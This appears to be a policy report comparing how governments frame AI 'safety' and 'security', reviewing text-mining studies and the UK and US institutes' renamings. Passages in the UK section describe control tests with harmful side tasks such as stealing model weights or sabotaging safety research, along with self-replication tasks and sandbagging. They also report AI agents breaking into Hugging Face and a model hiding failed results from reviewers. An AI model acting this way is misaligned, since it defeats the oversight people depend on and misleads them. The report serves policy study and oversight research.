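Here N is the total number of windows, S is the number that contain "safety", R is the number that contain the other word, B is the number that contain both, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 1 means the two words always appear together, 0 means they appear together as often as expected by chance, and −1 means they never appear together.

In the American texts, "safety" occurs in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15, and both in 14. The published scores fit a total of about 2,012 windows. By chance, the two words would appear together in about two windows (280 × 15 ÷ 2,012), so 14 is 6.7 times as many as expected. The logarithm of 6.7 (1.90) divided by the logarithm of 2,012 ÷ 14 (4.97) is 0.383.

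| Texts | Closest neighbour of "safety" or *anquan* | NPMI | Windows with the neighbour | Of these, windows with "safety" or *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | stability (*wending*) | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

(The headings above the American and EU counts in the paper appear to be in the wrong order, but the scores fit only this reading.)

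Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name. In their account, EU officials treat AI as a product that must not injure anyone, American officials as a machine that must perform reliably, and Chinese officials as something that could disturb social order.

### How much text lies behind the scores

The American result probably depends on a single mention of "robustness". When a 15-word window moves along a text one word at a time, each word stays inside it for 15 steps, so a word that occurs once appears in 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15, as does "reliability", the second-closest neighbour in the American texts. The two words may come from the same sentence, such as a list of qualities an AI system should have.

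NPMI tends to favour rare words like these. Damani and Ghonge warn that the measure it derives from "ignores the absolute amount of evidence". "Harm" shares 147 windows with "safety" in the American texts, more than any other word on the published list, but ranks only eighth by NPMI because it is common everywhere. Someone who ranked the words by shared windows would conclude that American officials connect safety mainly with harm, which is unsurprising and has little to do with engineering.

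The other two results are based on more occurrences. "Health" must occur at least 65 times in the EU texts to fill 975 windows. But EU lawmakers often write "health, safety and fundamental rights" as a set phrase, so the high score may reflect a drafting habit as much as a theory of safety. "Stability" must occur at least nine times in the Chinese texts, which is still little evidence for a claim about how a state understands *anquan*.

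The scores are also not comparable across countries. *Anquan* occurs in 2,294 of about 6,200 Chinese windows, so almost any word will often appear in the same window by chance. Even if "stability" had appeared only in windows with *anquan*, it could have scored only about 0.26. A word as rare as "robustness" could have reached 0.40 in the American texts. The lower Chinese score therefore does not mean that the link between *anquan* and stability is weaker.

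The totals also seem too low. A window that moves one word at a time produces roughly one window per word, so the American texts would contain about 2,000 words and the EU texts about 7,400, but the EU AI Act alone is many times longer. The software presumably discarded most of the words before counting, in which case a window of 15 remaining words could span several sentences.

Another comparison in the same data is more reliable and more relevant to the two phrases. EU drafters in this sample put "security" and "safety" together more often than American drafters did. In the EU texts, 53% of the windows that contain "security" also contain "safety" (460 of 866), compared with 24% in the American texts (67 of 285). However, the American figure may come from as few as 19 mentions of "security".

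### Do different word patterns prevent cooperation?

Guo and Zhang argue that their findings explain why governments struggle to coordinate AI policy. Governments have no common scale if one measures effects on rights, another measures failures in particular industries and a third measures threats to social order. The paper calls this "structural incommensurability" and describes coordination as "operationally impossible to align through mere technical adjustment".

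Word patterns cannot support such a strong claim. Two governments can agree on how to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks even if one treats the test as a matter of product rules and the other as a matter of national security. The EU and the United States already work together on evaluation in the international network of institutes. China is not a member, so its case is harder to judge.

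The type of document may also explain part of the difference. The EU AI Act is largely a product law, so "safety" appears in it alongside terms from product law. An executive order addressed to American agencies will naturally mention education, employment and finance, and the paper interprets these mentions as a sign of a market-based approach. A fairer test would compare the same kind of text from each government, such as speeches at one summit.

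The paper's finding that China emphasizes content is better supported. The words for generated content and labelling are the most influential in its map of the Chinese texts, meaning that they connect to other well-connected words. This matches what Chinese officials enforce. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts describe an ideal that officials may not follow, and they recommend case studies and fieldwork to find out.

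### How prominent safety is in national strategies

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, cover far more countries but address the simpler question of which aims a strategy mentions at all. They searched 205 countries and territories and found 95 with a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They coded 74 national documents and three regional ones. For each code, they copied the supporting passage into a spreadsheet so that another researcher could check the decision, then recorded 1 if the code was present and 0 if it was absent.

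| What the strategy contains | National strategies (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI as a principle | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity as a goal | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming a leader in AI as a goal | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Faveri and Bhasin interpret this as agreement on economic aims and the language of ethics, but much less on social commitments. They warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without policies to match. But a 1 can stand for a single sentence or a whole chapter, so the figures show how many governments raised a subject, not how much they cared about it.

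The three regions also differ in how closely national strategies follow the regional one. African strategies were closest to the African Union's, which omitted only two of the national goals. EU members' strategies matched the European Commission's on economic goals and regulation but mentioned national security more often. Some African countries published before the AU did, and all of them could have borrowed from the same foreign examples, so the match in Africa does not show that the AU's wording caused the national wording.

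Iluobe and Selvan tried to measure how much weight African governments give to safety, not just whether they mention it. They read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. They considered using software that sorts texts by topic, but judged the collection too small and too mixed for it.

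Their analysis divides safety into two kinds:

- **Proximate safety** concerns near-term risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. One example is the altered audio clips that spread during Kenya's 2022 elections. National laws and agreements with companies can deal with much of this.
- **Structural safety** concerns the longer-term risks of concentrated power, weaker oversight and AI whose goals conflict with human welfare.

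This division does not match the four kinds of risk used in this report. Proximate safety mostly covers misuse and social harm, while structural safety covers both loss of control and the social harm of concentrated power. An ordinary malfunction, such as a medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose, does not clearly fit either category.

The safety ratings for the strategies and the public statements were as follows.

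| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not rated |
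| Uganda | Not rated | Low |

All 14 strategies rated "high" for emphasis on economic development. Four governments rated lower on safety in their public statements than in their strategies, and only South Africa rated higher. This fits Iluobe and Selvan's warning that strategies often promise more than governments can carry out soon. Politicians may also have chosen cheerful subjects for speeches to investors.

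Iluobe and Selvan find that both sets of documents largely ignore structural risks. This is plausible for loss of control, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The safety column combines proximate and structural safety into one rating, so a reader can't tell from Nigeria's "high" whether its officials wrote anything about advanced systems. Iluobe and Selvan also don't report having two people rate the same documents separately and compare the results, so it is hard to know whether someone else would have rated Ghana "medium" instead of "medium-high".

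The text also doesn't match the ratings. The essay groups Ethiopia with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as countries that focus on adoption, although Ethiopia's strategy has a much higher safety rating than theirs. The low rating for Ethiopian speeches may explain the grouping. Nigeria's strategy has the top rating, but the essay places the country in an intermediate group.

The line between proximate and structural safety also affects the results. Iluobe and Selvan count Kenya's concerns about data colonialism and platform power as proximate, but they list dependence on foreign technology and concentrated power as structural. Counting Kenya's concerns as structural would make structural risks look less neglected. It would not change the finding on loss of control, since a dominant company can keep its AI under perfect control. They conclude that structural risks seem to get "no attention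 at all", which is an overstatement because the African Union's strategy mentions existential risks.

### Telling safety from security

A study can compare governments' use of "safety" and "security" only if it treats the two words separately. Faveri and Bhasin use a single code, "Ensure Safety and Security", under human-centred AI. National security shares a different code with law and order. A strategy that promises to protect hospital data from hackers would therefore receive the same code as one that promises to keep AI under human control. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that future studies add codes for AI safety frameworks.

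*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer tool that scores a policy text on five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. This tool also groups safety with security instead of scoring them separately. Each subject has a checklist. The safety and security checklist gives 25% of the weight to testing, 15% each to incident reports, cybersecurity and human oversight, and the rest to whistleblowers, outside audits and physical safety.

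The tool cuts a text into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model converts each passage and each checklist item into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings have similar numbers. Each item's score comes from the passage that matches it best. Carvão and colleagues developed the tool with 91 example policies and interviews with 24 experts, then tried it on 883 American policy texts. They also used two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, to classify the same texts by main subject.

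The three systems produced broadly similar totals for competition, civil rights and industrial policy. They differed mainly in which texts they classed as "safety and security" and which as "national security". Both checklists include cybersecurity, but the national security one emphasises hostile states and critical infrastructure, while the other emphasises testing and reporting. A bill that calls for protection from hackers without naming the attacker therefore fits either label.

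Even the 20 policies chosen as good examples of safety and security scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety and security (53.3). Carvão and colleagues consider this overlap a real feature of AI policy, since an attack on an AI system can be both an engineering failure and a threat to the state. That explanation is reasonable, but the overlap means that a count of American "safety" policies could change considerably depending on the software used.

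The tool also does not distinguish between clauses that support something and clauses that oppose it. A bill that exempted companies from safety tests might score high on testing because it discusses tests at length. All 883 texts are American, so the results cannot show how other governments use the words.

In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani of Japan's AI Safety Institute used five language models to compare the British institute's research agenda with nine other documents, from countries including Canada, France, South Korea and the United States. The models scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5 on 15 activities, which included safety evaluation and security as separate categories. The documents were most alike on safety science and international cooperation.

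The choice of model changed the scores substantially. Three human experts who rated two of the pairs mostly agreed with one another, but their scores differed from the models' by one to two points on average. A two-point gap is the difference between "limited overlap" and "largely aligned". The experts worked from summaries written by a model, which may have made it easier for them to agree.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has the advantage of more detailed categories. It covers 684 American federal documents, including proposals that never became law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded the documents for 24 risks, with separate entries for robustness, the security of AI systems and harm from several AI systems interacting. The model scored each risk as absent, briefly mentioned or covered in detail.

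Robustness and system security received much more attention than interacting AI systems. In this report, robustness and interacting systems both count as system risks, so a single "safety" code would have hidden the gap between them. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described governance measures in detail. Hung and colleagues stress that coverage measures attention to a risk, not protection from it. For example, a hospital's AI may fall under general medical law that never mentions AI, and their collection leaves out such laws.

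### One document for a whole country

International comparisons usually use one strategy per country, and the choice of document can determine the result. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers took the latest national AI strategy of each of 56 countries from x.Machina, a database they co-founded. They scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then used software to group countries with similar scores.

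| Group | Members include |
|---|---|
| Balanced, with more on ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Growth-oriented, with more on climate and data | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced, with more on the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Argentina |
| Little emphasis on any of the eight themes | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

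Antoine and Chalmers argue that these groups contradict the usual story of an American, a European and a Chinese model that other countries copy. Guo and Zhang found three distinct approaches, which seems to conflict with this, but they examined only those three governments, so they could not have discovered that India's strategy resembles China's. The two studies also measure different things. Two governments can give equal space to growth and public services in their strategies and still mean different things by "safety".

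None of the eight themes is safety or security, so the groups are not direct evidence about either. They are more useful as a warning against predicting a company's duties from its country's national strategy, which can leave some of them out. Italy and Germany are in different groups, yet companies in both countries have to follow the EU AI Act, including its rules on loss of control.

Antoine and Chalmers used the AI Action Plan of 2025 to place the United States on their map. They note that the legislative recommendations of March 2026, a shorter and narrower document, would have put it elsewhere. A researcher could mistake a difference between two kinds of document for a change of policy.

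Faveri and Bhasin left out strategies that were not in English, which removed Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, among others. Their study therefore includes few strategies from Latin America, where *seguridad* and *segurança* can each mean safety or security. Studies can also disagree about a document's status. Faveri and Bhasin list Morocco's strategy as still in progress at the end of 2025, while Iluobe and Selvan, who used documents available by mid-2026, give Morocco one of their two highest safety ratings.

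### What word counts can show about spending

None of these studies measures spending. They can show which governments named a harm and when. To test whether wording directs money, a researcher would also need budget records sorted into the same categories and covering the years before and after each document.

With data on both wording and spending, a researcher could compare the 15 strategies that make national security a goal with the 59 that do not, and see whether AI spending by defence and interior ministries later grew faster in the first group. A difference would not prove that the wording caused it. A government worried about a hostile neighbour might write "national security" into its strategy and raise the defence budget for the same reason. Strategies also often describe programmes that were funded before the strategy was written.

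The same comparison would be much harder for loss of control. Few strategies discuss it, and most of the coding schemes have no separate category for it. If a government increased its budget for "safety and security" by $50 million, a study with a single code for both terms would not show whether the money went to testing models for resistance to shutdown or to firewalls around government data.

How often strategies mention a topic is a poor guide to how much governments spend on it. Almost every strategy that Faveri and Bhasin coded supports AI research, but the 1 that marks this support in their spreadsheet could represent a billion-dollar programme or just a hope that universities will do more. The experts whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed said that the effects of laws similarly depend on years of funding and enforcement, and one wanted to add enforcement to every checklist.

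Faveri and Bhasin suggest that national security appears in so few AI strategies partly because governments deal with it elsewhere, as in Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy of 2026, which covers AI throughout. So even where an AI strategy doesn't mention national security, another ministry may have a large budget for it.

Job adverts and calls for grant proposals would be better material for these studies than strategies. They are closer to the point where officials commit money, often state a salary or an amount, and usually describe the work in enough detail to show which risk it addresses.

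## The United Kingdom before and after its institute changed name

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It kept its chair and still had no legal powers, so comparing its work before and after the change is a reasonable way to look for an effect of the name. A change of government complicates the comparison, because a Conservative government wrote the founding papers and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 chose the new name.

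### What "safety" covered in 2023

Conservative ministers had set bias aside before the institute opened. They wrote in the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (October 2023) that they did not want to play down misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international processes and each country's domestic policy could best deal with them.

The institute's remit followed in November and was wider. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether those harms were deliberate or accidental, and whether they were physical, psychological, social or economic. This definition covers system risk, misuse, attacks on AI and social harm.

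They defined AI security much more narrowly, as "protecting AI models and systems containing AI components from attacks by malicious actors". Both subjects were in the institute's scope, and it had a very broad mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" as AI advanced.

In the early tests, staff would examine whether models could help attackers, how models might affect society, whether users could break the safeguards, and whether a model might escape control by deceiving its operators or copying itself. The work on society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Ministers said the institute would not regulate companies, certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release a model.

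The AI Safety Institute's founding paper included social harm, and the institute announced in an early progress report that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts. At the time, the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release.

Some politicians already thought the government's idea of safety was too narrow. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee urged ministers to do more about near-term security and societal risks, as SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported. The institute's new name, adopted a year later, reflected only the security part of this request.

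### What Peter Kyle added and dropped

Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess frontier AI with the defence ministry's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

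Kyle maintained that the work would not change. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, went further and said its focus had been on security "from the start". This does not accurately describe the original remit, because the list of things to test for in November 2023, when Hogarth was already chair, included discrimination. It is a fairer description of the tests the institute published in its first year, most of which concerned misuse.

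The new name did not follow the government's own definition of "security". Kyle used the word for risks such as cyberattacks and fraud, which the 2023 paper would have counted under "safety". Under the old definition, the new name would have required the institute to give up most of its tests and concentrate on stolen models and poisoned data, which nobody seems to have suggested.

Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He argued that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, and that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from. Other programmes in his department, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias.

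Citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Kyle ended the letter by warning that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain could not afford to ignore this. The warning mattered because the institute's charter is little more than a set of ministerial statements. A manager who wanted to hire someone to study loss of control could cite it.

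The AI Now Institute's criticism was about defence rather than bias. Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the weaknesses of frontier models in national security, where an adversary could extract sensitive training data, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to such systems being declared safe before they were ready. Khlaaf thought evaluators needed to be independent of industry partnerships. This was a practical concern because the British institute tests Anthropic's models, and on the day of the renaming another government unit announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

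### The research agenda after the renaming

The institute published a new research agenda within three months of changing its name, and techUK (2025), a trade association, had described it to members by 6 May. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers 11 areas: six kinds of risk, two methods of measurement and three remedies.

| Kind of risk | Priorities for testing, 2023 | Research areas, 2025 |
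|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse |
| Misuse and attack on AI | System safety and security | Safeguard analysis |
| System risk, mainly loss of control | Loss of control | Autonomous systems, control, alignment |
| Mainly social harm | Societal impacts | Societal resilience, human influence |
| Any | | Science of evaluations, capabilities post-training |

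By this count, loss of control made up one of four areas in 2023 and three of 11 in 2025, almost the same share. The two lists are not fully comparable, though, because the 2023 list covered only tests. Of the six kinds of risk in the 2025 agenda, three are misuse and only one, autonomous systems, is mainly about loss of control. But two of the agenda's three remedies, control and alignment, are meant for models that act against their developers' wishes.

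Work on social harm also continued, in a different form. Societal resilience, a new activity for 2025, includes lost jobs, overreliance on AI and unreliable outputs that endanger health. Human influence covers manipulation and the emotional bonds people form with chatbots. Biased decisions are not on the list, as Kyle had instructed.

A count of areas does not show how many people work in each. Counting publications instead would underestimate the institute's work on misuse, much of which it keeps secret, and overestimate the share that goes to alignment. The agenda leaves out all details of dual-use science, which covers knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

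Two pages of the AI Security Institute's website give different impressions of its research. The "about" page lists seven examples, three of which (alignment, control and autonomy) concern loss of control. The home page promotes the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report and features two studies of what people might do with AI. One found that leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The other study, published in *Science*, measured how well chatbots persuade people.

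### Guarding against the model itself

Within about a month of changing its name, the institute was recruiting for work on loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* advertised jobs in the control and alignment teams as well as in the team that works against misuse.

The control team looks for ways to keep a model from doing serious damage even if it does not share its developer's aims. Its main concern is AI used inside an AI company, where an agent may have access to sensitive code. Researchers built simulations of such workplaces, called ControlArena. In each test an agent has a legitimate task and a harmful side task. The agenda listed four planned kinds of side task: stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), stealing secrets such as passwords, setting up an unauthorised copy inside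 the company, and sabotaging safety research. The tests measure whether safeguards, such as a second AI that monitors the first, catch the agent in time.

"Security" is a natural word for this work because the team treats the model much as a bank treats an employee who might be stealing. The agenda also calls for more research on what can be borrowed from defences against human threats.

The autonomous systems team tests whether models have the skills they would need to escape. It built 50 tasks related to self-replication, including one in which a model tries to smuggle out a model's weights while doing an ordinary job. The team also studies sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model might behave badly only after a certain date, only when it believes nobody is testing it, or only very rarely. If a model takes a forbidden action once in every 1,000 runs, testers who run it 100 times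 have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The team uses methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to work out how control could fail. One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and trace back the failures that could lead to it. This partly answers the complaint by Khlaaf and West that AI researchers borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. But the government has not decided how much risk is acceptable, so the institute can describe a failure but has no official limit to compare it with.

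The AI Security Institute's alignment team wants to build models that do not try to cause harm in the first place, and has started with honesty. One method it studies is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. An opponent's arguments may help the judge spot a lie, even on a subject too hard to judge alone. A known weakness is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need an impractically long time to refute it. The team hopes to find conditions under which this trick fails, and then check that real models meet them. In a post about its plans, the team wrote that no known technical remedy is reliable for systems beyond human-level AI.

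Grants followed a similar pattern. Before the renaming, the institute had invited applications for research on social harms. In March 2025, it promoted the Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per grant, to researchers working on misuse and loss of control. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on misaligned AI. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* tells applicants that they should help stop AI systems from acting in ways that threaten "our collective security". The phrase fits the new name, but people in the field have long called this kind of research AI safety.

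In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the AI Security Institute names Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the project's backers. Khlaaf's point about independence also applies here, though less strongly than to testing, because the money funds outside researchers, not evaluations of the backers' own models.

The institute's links with the security services have also helped its work on loss of control. Under its new name, the AI Security Institute advertised a job on a new team that would work out how AI agents could cause harm and what the government could do about it. The institute said in the advert that models of loss of control were far less developed than those for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. The team would improve the loss-of-control models with expertise from the national security community that universities and companies do not have.

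### What happened to bias

Kyle had said that other parts of government would handle bias. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) suggests that this has not gone well. The committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, reported that several regulators deal with some of the harms of AI but no single body coordinates them. One of its examples was software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It credited the government with important steps against some risks, "especially around national security".

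The institute might not have done much better, since it has no power over prisons. But its staff could have developed methods for measuring bias that regulators lacked the specialists to develop. The 2023 paper had proposed one such method, a tool for finding bias in training data.

### A laboratory that companies can refuse

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. This weakness dates from 2023 and is unrelated to the name, but it became more serious as models improved. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough and what companies had to report after such an incident.

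*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked AI companies that month to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

Narayan (2026) responded to the general alarm in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and gave the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards. He compared the moment to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The institute now faces the opposite problem, because Britain has more than a hundred technical experts but no law on frontier AI for them to enforce.

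The next day, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told members of parliament that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). On 18 November, the committee published its first findings in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British rules. These include the lack of any legal power to obtain models, halt a release or require incident reports, and weak controls on models that companies use only internally.

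The first item on the committee's list is that Britain has not defined which harms from AI are acceptable or where the limits lie. The committee wants the government to decide this and answer to Parliament for it. Such a definition would have far more effect than the institute's name, because officials could use it to justify stopping a release.

There are reasons to be cautious about compelling companies to submit their models for testing. As the committee acknowledged, most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. A law could make testing a condition for selling a model in Britain, but a company might respond by releasing its models there later, or by handing over only what the law required. Some companies now give the institute more than that, including a view of how they develop their models. A British law would also have put companies in an awkward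 position in September, with the British government demanding a model that the US government had asked them to hold back. Even so, voluntary access is hard to defend as a permanent arrangement if a phone call from another government can interrupt it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access and to help build a British industry of private AI testers, which they note would require ministers to widen its mandate beyond security research. They also advise it not to become a research funder, which is an argument against programmes such as the Alignment Project. Following that advice would hurt work on system risk, since companies have little reason to pay for alignment research that helps their competitors as much as themselves.

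### The letter to Burnham and the four guardrails

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, a warning about loss of control over AI. He had them publish it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Their central judgment, which they called highly uncertain, was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

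The directors were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, their evidence included AI leading 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If AI does more of the research and people understand less of it, a fault in one model could pass into the next before anyone notices.

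The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra supported the same conclusion. The model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected that it was being tested. When it reviewed transcripts with known safety violations, it missed the violation in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. This raises a concern for the control research described above, which relies partly on one AI to monitor another.

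Burnham presented the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and called for international agreement on four guardrails. As set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), they are:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
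- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Only the last guardrail mentions misuse, which was the main subject of Kyle's announcement in 2025. The first is a promise to prevent loss of control, and the middle two would help with any kind of risk. Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the group in 2027. He called this an agreement on "AI safety" and gave the AI Security Institute the job of drafting the technical standards. By then, "safety" and "security" had become almost interchangeable in British official language.

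The government still uses different methods for different risks. Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The government has no similar requirement for AI companies, which it asked to be transparent and offered independent testing. Voluntary cooperation would not be enough for the third guardrail, because independent experts cannot check a model that its developer refuses to show them. Britain is therefore asking other countries to accept a principle that it has not yet put into its own law.

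### Why the work on loss of control continued

The simplest explanation is that the name never determined what the institute worked on. The institute planned to test for loss of control in 2023, was hiring people to study it within weeks of the renaming, and warned the prime minister about it in 2026. Its staff also carried on with tests that the government's own definition of AI security did not cover, which supports this view.

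Bias is the exception, but ministers removed it from the institute's remit with an explicit instruction, not by changing the name. They could have given the same instruction to an institute for "safety". Their predecessors had done nearly the same in October 2023, when they kept bias off the agenda of a summit with "safety" in its title. The details of the remit seem to have mattered more than the institute's name.

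The new name may also have protected the work politically. In early 2025 the American vice president was dismissing AI safety, and a British minister who wanted research on loss of control to continue had good reason to call it a security risk, as Kyle did at the end of his letter. But neither Kyle nor Hogarth gave this as a motive, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. Canada's institute kept "safety" in its name and helped pay for the same alignment research. The new name also did not prevent the White House from interrupting the British institute's access to models in 2026. It may have helped more in London, in arguments with the Treasury or with ministers who cared mainly about growth, but such arguments rarely leave a public record.

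New capabilities best explain what happened in the autumn of 2026. Before then, a prime minister could treat loss of control as a distant problem for specialists. That became harder after agents had escaped from a test and AI had taken over a quarter of one company's research. The new capabilities gave the institute's work a much larger audience, but they did not create that work, since the control and alignment teams already existed by March 2025.

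Britain is also a weak test of whether a charter directs research, because Kyle's letter included loss of control in the institute's charter. The British record would look much the same whether staff worked on loss of control because of the letter's last paragraph or would have done so anyway. A better test would be an institute whose government changed its name and left loss of control out of its new charter.

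## The United States before and after its institute changed name

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and left loss of control out of its new charter. British ministers had also taken "safety" out of their institute's name, but had not dropped loss of control from its remit. In the autumn of 2026 the American institute changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and kept almost exactly the same charter.

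### What Biden's order counted as a danger

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute two days later. The order focused particularly on large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, and gave three examples of such threats. The first two, helping people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction and enabling powerful cyberattacks, are forms of misuse. The third, the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception, is loss of control. The order required companies that trained such models to report their safety test results to the government.

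The department told the institute to evaluate the most advanced models and develop standards for safety, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. The institute later said its mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Together, these texts covered all four kinds of risk.

The institute's tests covered fewer subjects than the texts setting out its work. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. That November and December it published the results of joint tests with the British institute on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The last of these bears on system risk, because a model that is good at AI research could help build its own successor. Neither evaluation had a section on bias or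 on whether the model deceived its operators. The institute therefore had little published testing to cut when a new charter omitted those subjects.

### Taking out "safety" one text at a time

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The institute survived, presumably because the Commerce Department had set it up separately. It took no part in the Paris summit three weeks later, where Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

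In March the institute sent the scientists in its research consortium a revised cooperation agreement. According to WIRED, the new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and it made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. The old version had encouraged research into models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. The new one also dropped a mention of tools for tracing and labelling synthetic content.

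This is the American government's most direct attempt to change research by changing words, and it mostly affected research on social harm. Scientists who studied whether hiring software disadvantaged women had one less reason to take part. Those who studied whether models deceive their operators could no longer use the usual name for their subject, but they could describe it as security or reliability instead. The word "safety" was removed from the consortium's name in May 2026.

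If a leaked draft press release was accurate, the administration was ready to keep "safety" in the institute's name less than a week before dropping the word. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* recounts that on 27 May 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", then promised not to regulate the answer. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the draft used that name and left the body with largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June, Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

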